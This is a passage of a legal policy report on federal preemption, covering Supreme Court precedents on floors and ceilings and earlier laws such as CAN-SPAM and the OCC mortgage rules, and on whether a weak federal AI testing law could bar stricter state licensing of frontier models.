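# Federal preemption and the risk that a weak national AI testing law limits what states can require

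## What preemption is and when a federal rule becomes a limit

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Congress and the states can both regulate most kinds of business, and their rules sometimes conflict. The clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to apply it, even over their own state's law. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), lists drugs, banking, air travel, securities, car safety and tobacco among the industries that preemptive federal statutes shape.

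Some states have passed safety laws for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Since 2025, Congress has debated whether to override state AI laws. It could pass a law that lets the federal government test advanced models but not block their release, and that bars states from requiring more.

As of early December 2026, federal testing of AI models relies on voluntary arrangements with developers, including the framework President Trump called for in June. No federal statute preempts state frontier AI laws. Proposals to change this include the House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick path to a law. Later that month,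 News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) concluded that a measure on electricity costs was the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections.

### The kinds of preemption

Congress can preempt state law explicitly, which lawyers call express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier," and the Supreme Court relied on those words to stop a state from policing how airlines advertise fares. Small differences in wording greatly affect which state laws are preempted. Federal meat-inspection law forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California slaughterhouse rules were preempted under that phrase even though, as Adkins and colleagues point out, a slaughterhouse could have obeyed both sets of rules.

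Courts can also infer preemption that Congress did not state, which is called implied preemption. One form is field preemption, in which federal law occupies a whole subject and leaves states no room to regulate it. Nuclear safety is such a field. States may not add their own radiation-safety rules for power plants, but the Supreme Court let California make new plants wait for a solution to waste storage because the state's reasons were economic. Inside an occupied field, a state law is preempted even if it agrees with federal law or sets a stricter standard.

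The other form is conflict preemption. Sometimes nobody could obey both laws, which the Supreme Court calls "impossibility." In the Court's example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state forbids the sale of avocados with less than 8%. No seller could satisfy both, so the state rule would be preempted. More often, the dispute is over whether state law is an "obstacle" to what Congress set out to do. Federal car-safety rules once let manufacturers choose among airbags and other restraints, partly so that drivers would come to accept airbags gradually. In 2000, the Court held that federal law preempted a lawsuit faulting Honda for leaving out a driver's airbag, because the suit would defeat that plan.

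The airbag case shows that people drafting a statute cannot count on a savings clause to prevent implied preemption. A savings clause lists state laws that a federal statute leaves in force, and the one in the car-safety law preserved liability under common law (the judge-made law of negligence and similar wrongs). The injured driver still lost because the clause protected the claim only from express preemption.

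A preemption clause must also give private parties a right or impose a restriction on them, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to states. Adkins and colleagues cite the airline statute, which gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints, although it is worded as a command to the states. A preemptive AI law would give a similar right to developers.

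### Floors and ceilings

A federal rule is a floor if states may set stricter requirements, and a ceiling if they may not, even where the federal rule demands little. Glicksman and Levy (2007) explain in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation* that a ceiling needs more justification than a floor. A floor follows almost automatically from federal supremacy, since no state can excuse a company from a federal duty by adopting a weaker one. A ceiling requires a further decision by Congress, which needs some other reason to forbid stricter state rules because they do not usually hinder enforcement of the federal rule.

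The Clean Air Act contains both a floor, which states can exceed, and a ceiling, which they cannot. States such as California and Connecticut have set air-quality standards stricter than the federal ones, which the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* cites as an example of a floor. But the Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, and California has been able to exceed the federal car standards only with a federal waiver. The Act also provides that "No State shall require certification, inspection, or any other approval" of a new car's emissions before its first sale. The same provision written for "frontier model" instead of "motor vehicle" would abolish state licensing of AI models, even if the federal government required no approval of its own.

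An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a federal law requires developers to give government testers 30 days of access to each new frontier model before release. The testers may report what they find but cannot block the release. Suppose also that one state prohibits anyone from releasing a model there without a license from a state authority. A developer finishes a model on March 1, and on day 20 the federal testers discover that it gives usable help with attacks on power grids.

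If the federal law has a floor clause ("nothing in this Act prevents a state from imposing stricter requirements"), the developer must both give the 30 days of access and apply for the license. Based on its own review, the state authority can refuse approval until the developer fixes the fault.

If the federal law has a ceiling clause ("no state may require approval of a model before release"), the state's license requirement is void. The testers can warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the developer may release the model on day 31.

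| Law in force | What the developer owes before release in that state | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| State license only | State approval | The state |
| Federal testing law with a floor | 30 days of federal access and state approval | The state |
| Federal testing law with a ceiling | 30 days of federal access | Neither government |

If Congress wrote neither clause, a court would have to decide. The developer could obey both laws, so it could not rely on impossibility. It would do better to argue that Congress picked 30 days to balance caution and speed, and that a license upsets that balance, much as the airbag suit upset the federal plan for restraints. The state would answer that Congress had set only a minimum.

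### From access to licensing

The 30-day law is one of several powers that a government might hold over a model. They form a ladder:

1. Voluntary access. The developer lets testers in by agreement and may refuse or withdraw.
2. Compelled access. The law obliges the developer to open the model to testers and penalizes refusal. What the testers find binds nobody.
3. Power to delay. An authority may hold a release back, for a set time or until the developer repairs a fault. If the authority does nothing, the release goes ahead.
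4. Licensing. The developer may not train or release the model until an authority approves. If the authority does nothing, the model stays where it is.

An access-only testing law requires developers, at most, to give testers access to their models, and it leaves the decision to release with the developer. It may still do some good, because a developer that learns of a serious flaw may fix it without being ordered to, and one that ignores a warning risks the warning becoming public later.

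At every level of federal regulation, Congress makes a separate choice about whether to preempt state law. It can combine licensing with a ceiling on state rules, and it came close to this in nuclear power, where private plants operate under strict federal licensing and states may not regulate their radiation safety. It can make a substantive federal standard a floor, as it did for hazardous waste, where states may impose more stringent requirements. It can also regulate very little and still keep the states out. Congress did this deliberately in the Airline Deregulation Act, when it freed fares and routes from most government control and barred state rules so that states could not undo that decision.

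The last pairing, a weak federal rule with a ceiling, is the one at issue for AI safety. It leaves people with less protection than no federal law would, wherever a state has a stricter law or would have passed one later. Residents of a state that would never have regulated frontier models gain whatever protection the federal testing provides, while residents of the state with the license lose a veto over dangerous releases. Nobody can quantify the net effect nationally, partly because it depends on laws that no legislature has written yet.

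Some proposals have offered even less than access in exchange for limiting what states can require. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, an opinion piece opposed to the plan, notes that the accompanying framework includes no safety evaluation of frontier models before deployment. The framework was a four-page set of recommendations rather than a bill, so Congress could have added such an evaluation when drafting the law.

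A moratorium, by contrast, suspends state authority for a period without putting a federal standard in its place. Alvarez (2025) draws this distinction in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Alvarez argues that the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would in practice have worked much like broad preemption, with no federal safeguards in return. Alvarez would accept narrow preemptive laws that come with strong federal protections.

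### Buzbee's argument and the case for one rule

*Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee, 2007), the standard article on regulatory floors and ceilings, argues that a federal ceiling, which guards against too much regulation, displaces more state authority than a floor, which guards against too little. Under a floor, state regulators can still go further, and so can courts hearing lawsuits, where people with different incentives uncover different evidence. Under a ceiling, neither can. Buzbee calls a ceiling a "unitary federal choice", meaning that one institution decides, at one time, for everybody.

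A federal ceiling lets one institution set the limit for every state, and regulators often don't choose well. They work from uncertain information, much of it held by the companies they regulate. Industries capture agencies, and legislatures leave old rules in place long after the facts have changed. Under a federal floor, a state that notices the standard has become too weak can adopt a stricter one. Under a ceiling, it has to persuade the same federal institution that made the mistake or failed to revisit it, and the rule stays in place until that institution acts. Outdated rules are a particular concern for AI because the technology changes so fast.

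A weakness of the argument for floors is that no state can lower a floor that Congress sets too high. Floors protect only against federal rules that leave too much risk in place, so someone who thinks overregulation is the likelier or more serious mistake has less reason to prefer them. Buzbee (2008), in *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity*, also accepts that ceilings are sometimes appropriate.

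Defenders of ceilings reply that they want a single final choice, because a manufacturer can then plan without fear that another authority will change the rules. The history of car emissions supports this reply. Glicksman and Levy recount that in 1965 a Senate committee feared disorder for manufacturers, dealers and drivers if each state set its own standard. Two years later, a House committee considered whether carmakers could avoid the problem by building every car to the strictest state's rule. It objected that buyers across the country would then pay more for a benefit that only one region enjoyed.

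Something similar could happen with AI models, which developers can offer to the whole country at once. If one large state refused a license, the developer might withhold the model from that state alone or from the whole country. In the second case, people in other states would have to wait on a regulator they had no part in choosing. *Supreme Court Preemption*, a study of product-liability law, argues that a national and international market for products undermines the claim that individual states are the best level of government to regulate them. *Backdoor Federalization* (Issacharoff and Sharkey, 2006) is mostly about circumstances where two common arguments for state regulation fail, namely that states can experiment with policy and that they stay close to their voters.

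These are good reasons for having one rule, but they don't settle how strict it should be, since a strict national rule would give a developer the same certainty as a lax one. When Congress barred most states from setting their own car emissions standards, it set up a federal program to control those emissions. An access-only testing law with a ceiling would remove the state license without giving the federal government any power over release.

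The other common argument for federal control is expertise, which seems especially strong for AI because few states could assemble a team able to test a frontier model. Writing about environmental regulation, Glicksman and Levy argue that superior federal knowledge justifies a federal role in producing information and passing it to the states, but is not a particularly powerful reason for the federal government to regulate as well. By that reasoning, skill at testing models is a reason for the federal government to run the tests and share the results, but barring states from acting on them would need a different justification.

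## How courts have treated weak federal rules and stronger state ones

If Congress passed the 30-day testing law without addressing state rules, a developer could avoid a state licensing requirement only by persuading a court that the law implicitly preempted it. That would be difficult, because since 1978 the Supreme Court has usually let stronger state rules stand alongside weak federal ones. In most cases where it struck down a state rule, a federal agency had made a definite decision about the same risk, Congress had written a preemption clause, or both.

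These decisions apply imperfectly to AI licensing. In most of them, an injured person sued a manufacturer for damages. Only a few, including the two oldest, tested a state's own regulatory scheme.

### Oil tankers and nuclear plants

In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1978), the Supreme Court reviewed Washington State's limits on oil tankers in Puget Sound. Tankers of 40,000 to 125,000 deadweight tons needed either safety features such as double bottoms or a tug escort, and larger ones could not enter. A lower court struck down the whole law because Congress had given the Coast Guard power over tanker design and traffic. The Supreme Court mostly agreed but left part of the law standing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1978).

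The Court considered each of the state's rules separately. Washington State could not require a different hull for a ship that the Coast Guard had found safe, because Congress wanted uniform national standards for tanker construction. The Court upheld the tug rule. The Coast Guard could have required tugs in Puget Sound, but it had neither done so nor decided that they were unnecessary, and the state was free to act until it did one or the other. The Court struck down the size ban because the Coast Guard already let only one vessel of 70,000 tons or more through a narrow strait there at a time, which the Court read as a decision that no outright ban was needed.

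A federal agency's inaction leaves room for state rules, but a decision by the agency that no rule is needed can preempt them. Much of the later litigation is about whether an agency made such a decision or simply did not act.

Washington State lost more of its tanker rules in *United States v. Locke* (2000), including requirements on crew training. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Curbs State Rules on Tankers* reported that fourteen nations had protested to the State Department about the rules. States kept the power to set rules suited to local waters. But the Court refused to assume anything in the state's favor, because the federal government had regulated shipping since the country's earliest years. AI developers could make the same argument about any subject closely tied to national security or foreign policy.

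In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. The ban was to last until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently. The utility had two good arguments. Federal regulators had concluded that it was safe to go on licensing plants, and Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act largely to promote nuclear power. The Court answered that a finding of safety does not establish that a plant makes economic sense, and that Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power at all costs.

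People sometimes use the case to argue that AI safety could become an exclusively federal field, as radiation safety is. It is a poor model for an access-only testing law, because federal licensing covers the whole nuclear field, and in 1959 Congress specified which powers the states could take over.

A state might still copy California and justify an AI license on economic grounds, such as what a major cyberattack would cost its power companies and insurers. Courts may not examine that explanation closely. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, and three justices in the majority refused on principle to consider whether the state's real motive was safety.

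### Light review in Medtronic v. Lohr

Medical devices come closest to a controlled comparison because the same preemption clause covers products that went through very different amounts of federal review. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, the maker of a high-risk device such as a pacemaker normally needs premarket approval, which requires giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A lighter route, called 510(k) after a section of the original act, requires the maker to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one that may be sold without approval.

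Congress meant the lighter 510(k) review as an exception, so that companies with devices already on sale in 1976 would not have a monopoly while newcomers waited. Instead, it became the usual route to market. According to a 1983 House report, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 new high-risk devices introduced since the law passed had come through 510(k).

One of them was a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA cleared it in 1982, less than two months after Medtronic applied. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with that lead in 1987. It failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. She sued under Florida law, alleging negligent design, careless manufacture and inadequate warnings.

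Medtronic relied on the preemption clause, which forbids states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. It argued that FDA clearance amounted to a federal requirement about the lead's design, and that a jury verdict for Lohr would add to that requirement.

In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), all nine Supreme Court justices rejected Medtronic's argument that FDA clearance of its pacemaker lead barred a state-law claim over the lead's design. The FDA had compared the lead with an older product without formally reviewing whether either was safe, so a dangerous lead could pass if the older one was equally dangerous. The agency told Medtronic in its clearance letter that clearance was not official approval and that the company would break the law by suggesting otherwise. The Court noted that FDA staff spent an average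 of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a clearance.

Those numbers come from testimony that an FDA official gave Congress in 1987. Shapiro (2015), in *Federal Courts Erroneously Continue to Claim that FDA Only Spends 20 Hours*, objected that judges were still repeating the lower figure decades later. When Shapiro's law firm asked the FDA for documents with a newer figure, the agency replied that it had none. But the holding doesn't depend on the number of hours, because a reviewer could spend 200 hours establishing that two pacemaker leads are equivalent without deciding whether they are safe.

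The justices split 5–4 on Lohr's manufacturing and warning claims, where the FDA did have binding rules. Those rules were general requirements for nearly all devices, such as having a quality assurance program and labeling known hazards. The majority held that these rules did not preempt Lohr's claims. The Court explained that the case would have been different if federal officials had weighed the competing interests on a particular question, reached a clear conclusion and imposed it on manufacturers through a specific mandate.

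The majority also relied on the generality of Florida's law, which requires manufacturers of all products to take care. A state license for frontier models would lack that protection because it would apply only to products covered by the federal law. Justice Breyer, whose vote decided the case, gave less weight to the distinction between lawsuits and regulation. If a federal rule required a two-inch wire in a hearing aid and a state agency required a one-inch wire, the state rule would be preempted, and Breyer saw no reason to treat a jury's demand for a one-inch wire differently.

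### Choosing not to require something

*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is the best precedent for anyone who wants to turn a modest federal rule into a ceiling on state requirements. Honda won the case despite a savings clause in the federal law. Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag. Federal rules at the time required only 10% of a maker's new cars to have an airbag or another automatic restraint, and the share rose each year.

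The vote was 5–4. The majority stressed that the Department of Transportation had deliberately rejected a requirement for airbags in every car because a mix of restraints would let it compare them, lower costs and avoid a public backlash. The federal government's lawyers supported Honda, and the majority gave some weight to the department's account of its purposes.

Two years later, in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court unanimously reached the opposite result. Jeanne Sprietsma had fallen from a motorboat, and the propeller killed her. Her husband argued that the outboard motor should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied the question and decided in 1990 not to require guards. Mercury Marine argued that this decision was a federal policy that state law could not contradict.

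The justices looked at why the Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards. It lacked the data to support one requirement for every kind of boat, and no single guard suited them all. It had not concluded that boats were better off without guards, or that manufacturers should be free to choose. Its decision not to regulate yet was therefore consistent with letting states decide in the meantime.

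Under *Geier* and *Sprietsma*, *Ray*'s distinction depends on why a federal body declined to require a safeguard. If it declined because it didn't know enough, it has not preempted state requirements, but it may well have if it declined because the safeguard would defeat one of its goals. AI testers are often unsure what a model can do, so lack of knowledge will frequently be the true reason.

### Full approval in Riegel v. Medtronic

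The Supreme Court considered the device clause again in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), this time for a product that had been through the long review. The FDA had approved Medtronic's balloon catheter in 1994. Two years later, a doctor inflated one inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery to 10 atmospheres, although the label set a limit of 8 and advised against using the catheter in arteries like his. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery.

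The Court ruled for Medtronic 8–1. It left *Lohr* in place and used its reasoning to reach the opposite result. A manufacturer seeking premarket approval submits an application, typically multivolume, with its safety studies and a full description of how the device is designed and made. The FDA weighs the benefits to patients against the risks and may refuse approval. If it approves the device, the manufacturer must make it almost exactly as described and get permission for any change that affects safety. The approved design is therefore a federal requirement, and a New York jury that demanded a safer catheter would be adding to it.

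Justice Scalia's opinion also defended the result as policy, arguing that the FDA may accept a dangerous device because it saves more people than it harms, while a jury sees the injured patient but not the people the device helped. The argument is serious, and it applies to AI models with large benefits and large risks, but it assumes that a federal regulator has weighed the two. In 2005 the FDA gave premarket approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 through 510(k). No federal regulator had done that weighing for the cleared devices, and under *Lohr* their makers could still be sued over design.

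These two decisions are strong evidence against the idea that weak federal review by itself limits what states can require. An access-only testing law is weaker than 510(k) review in an important respect, because the FDA can refuse to clear a device. Even if federal staff spent well over 1,200 hours testing a frontier model, the developer would have no federal decision to invoke against a state's if the law gave the staff's findings no effect.

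The comparison is less reassuring for states once Congress writes a preemption clause. California had required approval of medical devices since 1970, and 13 states had device statutes by 1976. Justice Ginsburg, who dissented in *Riegel*, thought Congress had written the clause to deal with state schemes like these. Justice Stevens agreed with that history but still voted for Medtronic because the clause's text covered more than Congress had envisioned. A provision aimed at state regulators therefore blocked claims by injured patients 32 years later. Even for a lightly reviewed device, a state approval scheme would have been harder to defend than Lora Lohr's claims were, because such schemes were exactly what Congress had in mind.

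Both decisions allowed one kind of state law, which lets people sue over conduct that already violates a federal requirement, because such a law adds a remedy but no new duty. This matters a good deal where federal duties are demanding. But if the only federal duty is to admit testers, a state could punish a developer for little more than refusing them access.

### Drug labels and seat belts

The FDA reviews new drugs at least as closely as new devices, but Congress never extended the device clause to drugs. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows the effect of that omission. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. A Vermont jury found for Levine, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3.

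The majority found that Wyeth could have obeyed both sets of rules because FDA regulations let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for permission. It also rejected the claim that FDA approval was meant to stop states from requiring stronger warnings. In the preamble to a 2006 regulation, the agency had announced that its approval of a label was both a floor and a ceiling. The Court gave this statement no weight because the FDA had reversed a longstanding position without first asking the states or the public to comment, and because Congress had known about lawsuits over drugs for decades and let them continue.

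An agency cannot make its own rule a ceiling on state requirements just by declaring it one. But generic drug makers won in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) because federal law required them to use the same label as the brand-name product. They could not add a warning on their own, so they could not comply with both federal and state law. The equivalent for AI would be a federal rule against altering a model after testing without the testers' consent.

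The Court also narrowed *Geier* in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on crash while wearing only a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a minivan. Federal rules allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat. Mazda made what looked like Honda's argument, that the government had given manufacturers a choice and the lawsuit would take it away.

No justice accepted Mazda's argument. The Department of Transportation had left the choice of belt open mainly because shoulder belts in the seats at issue seemed too expensive for the safety they added. It had no wider plan that depended on a mixture of belts. Many federal safety standards are limited by cost, and Justice Breyer, who had also written *Geier*, pointed out that Mazda's argument would turn all of them into maximums. Under this decision, a developer arguing that a 30-day test strikes the proper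 balance between caution and speed would need evidence that Congress meant to protect release on day 31, rather than choosing 30 days because it thought that was all the testers could manage.

### Express clauses since 2016

Most decisions that favored the states drew on a presumption against preemption. In areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as health and safety, judges assume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless that purpose was clear. In *Lohr*, the justices applied this presumption even to the wording of a preemption clause and therefore read the clause narrowly.

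*Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) ended the presumption against preemption, which had helped states, in cases where the federal statute has an express preemption clause. Puerto Rico's public utilities were deep in debt, and federal bankruptcy law did not let the territory authorize them to file for bankruptcy, so it passed its own restructuring law. But the federal code also bars states from running their own municipal bankruptcy systems. The Court held, 5–2, that Puerto Rico counted as a state for that purpose, so its law was preempted. The majority wrote that judges should look to the plain wording of an express preemption clause and apply no presumption either way.

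Puerto Rico could therefore use neither the federal remedy nor its own. The majority acknowledged the problem and left it to Congress, which passed a rescue law within weeks. A state could be in a similar position if a federal law expressly preempted its AI licensing requirement. Judges would be unlikely to save the requirement because the federal law put nothing equivalent in its place. The presumption against preemption still helps states when a federal statute has no preemption clause, as would be the case with a testing law that didn't mention state requirements.

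In *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court enforced another express preemption clause. Federal pesticide law forbids state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and approved a label with no cancer warning. A jury found that the company had failed to warn users about a cancer risk, and the Supreme Court reversed a Missouri court that had let the verdict stand.

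The Supreme Court's 7–2 vote did not follow the usual ideological lines. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, lists Justices Sotomayor and Kagan in the majority. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) quotes the central step in the Court's reasoning: the EPA's determination that the label needed no cancer warning was itself a federal labeling requirement, which a state jury could not alter. Dechert, another law firm, notes that the Court relied on *Riegel* and signaled that the same analysis covers similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

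*Durnell* shows how a federal decision to require nothing can become a ceiling. Two things had to be in place, an express clause and an official approval of that particular label. The cases on reviewed products sort themselves accordingly:

| Case | Federal review | Preemption clause for the product | Did the state claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* (1996) | Light clearance | Yes | Yes |
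| *Riegel* (2008) | Full approval | Yes | No |
| *Wyeth* (2009) | Full approval | No | Yes |
| *Durnell* (2026) | Registration and label approval | Yes | No |

An access-only testing law that did not mention the states would involve only light federal review and contain no preemption clause. None of the four cases had that combination, but the lack of full approval was enough to save the state claim in *Lohr*, as was the lack of a preemption clause in *Wyeth*.

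### A testing law that is silent on the states

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* comes close to this. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced it in February with two colleagues. It would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests models by agreement with developers. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that a version of the bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024.

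Some advocates of preemption think the bill would do more to preempt state laws than its sponsors advertise. Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that it would let federal agencies occupy the entire field of AI regulation and so preempt state AI laws by implication. The post, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, calls this subtler than an explicit preemption clause.

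The argument relies on a quotation describing CAISI as helping agencies develop voluntary best practices "to best fulfill their [regulatory] missions." Jung joined two separate provisions and added the word "regulatory," but neither provision gives any agency power to regulate a developer. The first gives CAISI the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The second, in a long list of functions, has CAISI produce resources so that agencies can run their own evaluations "to best fulfill their missions."

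Under the rest of the bill's testing title, CAISI would work from public information or whatever companies volunteered. A separate program, which would expire after seven years, would let developers have their models tested, and a rule of construction makes clear that nobody has to disclose anything to it. CAISI's parent agency would gain no enforcement authority. Even the 30-day law goes further, because it compels access. If the federal government occupied a field in this way, no federal rules would apply there.

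Jung writes that the Act would "enable" agencies to occupy the field, which could mean that they would do so later by writing their own rules. They would need another statute to give them that power. Even then, a large body of rules might not be enough to occupy the field, because the Supreme Court has long been reluctant to infer from the extent of federal regulation alone that Congress meant to take over a whole area of health and safety. Justice Breyer repeated the point in *Lohr*.

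A developer's lawyer would do better to argue that state licensing is an obstacle to Congress's purposes. The bill opens by declaring that AI policy should "maximize the potential, development, and use" of the technology. It also has CAISI work toward national standards in several industries. By passing it, Congress would have chosen voluntary testing over compulsory testing, an obvious alternative, much as the Department of Transportation had chosen a mixture of restraints.

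These arguments look weak against the case law. The declaration is vaguer than the federal purpose of promoting nuclear power, which did not stop California from blocking new plants. Voluntary testing resembles the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards more than it resembles the airbag plan, unless the record shows that Congress thought mandatory rules would do harm. The bill also orders a study of regulatory obstacles to AI, but the study covers only federal statutes and regulations, which suggests that the bill has no hidden purpose of removing state rules. A court would probably uphold a state license alongside this Act.

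The bill could also hamper states in practice by limiting their access to federal test results. Federal testers could not share material that a company marked confidential, and could release only aggregated results with the names removed. A state authority deciding whether to license a model might not see what CAISI had found about it, and might have to repeat the work.

Congress or an agency could strengthen the case for implied preemption without mentioning the states. The most important change would be to have testing end in a formal decision. If federal officials weighed a model's benefits against its risks and certified it as fit for release, a state that refused a license on the same grounds would contradict them, as Washington State did when it insisted on its own tanker designs. A binding rule that rejected a safeguard because it would defeat a federal aim would make the case resemble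 *Geier*. A statement in the statute that no model should wait longer than 30 days would strengthen the case for preempting state licensing. Voluntary guidelines would not have this effect, because only binding federal law can preempt state law.

Court rulings are harder to predict where national security is involved. The Young-Cantwell bill provides for classified testing at the national laboratories, including tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers could cite *Locke* to argue that states get no presumption in their favor on such subjects, and states would answer that protecting residents from dangerous products is a traditional state responsibility. No Supreme Court decision settles whether a frontier model should be treated as a national security matter or as a dangerous product.

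The outcome would also depend heavily on how the state wrote its law. A law that barred release until the developer had been through CAISI's program would be the easiest to challenge, because it would make compulsory what Congress had left voluntary. A law that used the state's own reviewers and standard would be harder to challenge.

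## Earlier federal laws that displaced stronger state rules, 2003 to 2022

Courts have seldom treated a weak federal rule as a limit on what states can require, but Congress and federal agencies have deliberately set such limits several times. Between 2003 and 2016, they displaced stronger state rules on junk email, mortgages, toxic chemicals and food labels. For email and food labels, Congress wrote a preemption clause into the statute. For mortgages, a bank regulator announced a broad new reading of old banking laws. For chemicals, Congress let a federal safety review hold back new state restrictions before it was known whether a federal rule would follow.

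All four changes came with at least some federal duties for companies, so none is as limited as a federal testing law that provides only for access and bars states from requiring more. They still show how long a state can go without its own rule before a federal one replaces it, and how much weaker the replacement may be.

### Junk email

California passed one of the country's strictest spam laws in September 2003. It allowed companies to send advertising email only to existing customers and people who had opted in, and recipients could sue for $1,000 per message. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004.

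President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, and it took effect on January 1, 2004. It lets a company email anybody until that person asks it to stop, a rule known as opt-out. Government authorities and internet providers can sue violators, but ordinary recipients cannot.

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 supersedes any state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages." It exempts state rules against falsity or deception, as well as laws that are not specific to email, such as trespass and contract law. Thirty-eight states had passed spam laws by the time of the Act, which left little of them in force beyond their provisions on deception. Courts later narrowed those provisions too. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), a federal appeals court rejected claims under Oklahoma law over inaccurate sender information because the errors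 were not material.

Congress ordered studies of stronger federal measures instead of enacting them. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) six months to plan a national do-not-email registry and 18 months to report on requiring advertisers to label their messages in the subject line. The FTC advised against both. Its objection to the registry was reasonable, since spammers could have used the list to find working addresses. But the states had already lost their own powers by the time the FTC answered. A preemptive AI law could likewise bar state licensing immediately while only ordering a study of federal licensing.

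It is hard to tell how much Californians lost, because much spam came from senders who ignored every law. Europeans kept receiving spam after the European Union adopted an opt-in rule in 2002. Californians' clearest loss was the right to sue, which did not depend on a regulator's budget or priorities.

### Mortgages and the 2004 bank rules

North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999. By the end of 2007, thirty states and the District of Columbia had statutes on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), according to *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* by White, Reid and colleagues. The stronger laws restricted features such as prepayment penalties and large final "balloon" payments, and some required lenders to check that a borrower could afford the loan. Other states did little more than copy a 1994 federal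 statute that applied to almost no mortgages.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, first intervened on August 5, 2003, when it issued an order stating that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or the bank's subprime lending subsidiary. It then published a nationwide rule on January 13, 2004, effective February 12, according to an OCC bulletin (2004).

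The OCC's 2004 rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals*, exempted national banks from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their lending powers. It listed the kinds of state law that no longer applied to their mortgages, including licensing requirements. In place of the state laws, the OCC prohibited banks from lending mainly on a home's foreclosure value without regard to whether the borrower could repay, and banned unfair and deceptive practices.

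The OCC relied on existing law, namely its general power to make rules and a statute that lets national banks make real estate loans subject to "such restrictions and requirements" as the Comptroller prescribes. A federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument about adjustable-rate mortgages in 1983. This gave the OCC a firmer basis than the FDA had when it tried to use a preamble to stop states from requiring stronger warnings than those on federally approved drug labels. If Congress gave a federal AI office similarly open-ended power to set requirements for frontier models, a later administration might use it to override state licensing without another vote in Congress.

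The OCC made a serious case for uniform rules. Customers moved between states, credit markets had become national, and banks said complying with many local laws was expensive. Six banks estimated their start-up costs for one California credit card warning at about $44 million. The OCC also argued that Georgia's law had driven lenders out of the state and stopped investors from buying certain Georgia mortgages. But Georgia's legislature had begun to correct its own mistake by weakening the law in March 2003, five months before the OCC's order.

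State banking regulators, attorneys general and several members of Congress objected. They doubted that the OCC had the authority to do this or could protect consumers adequately. The OCC replied that it had the resources to enforce the law and had already won hundreds of millions of dollars in restitution.

### What happened to the loans

The rules exempted national banks from state lending laws but not independent mortgage companies, which created something close to a natural experiment. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) used it in *The Preemption Effect* to test whether loans became riskier. Of the approximately 1.1 million mortgages they studied, all made between 2002 and 2006, nearly a quarter fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

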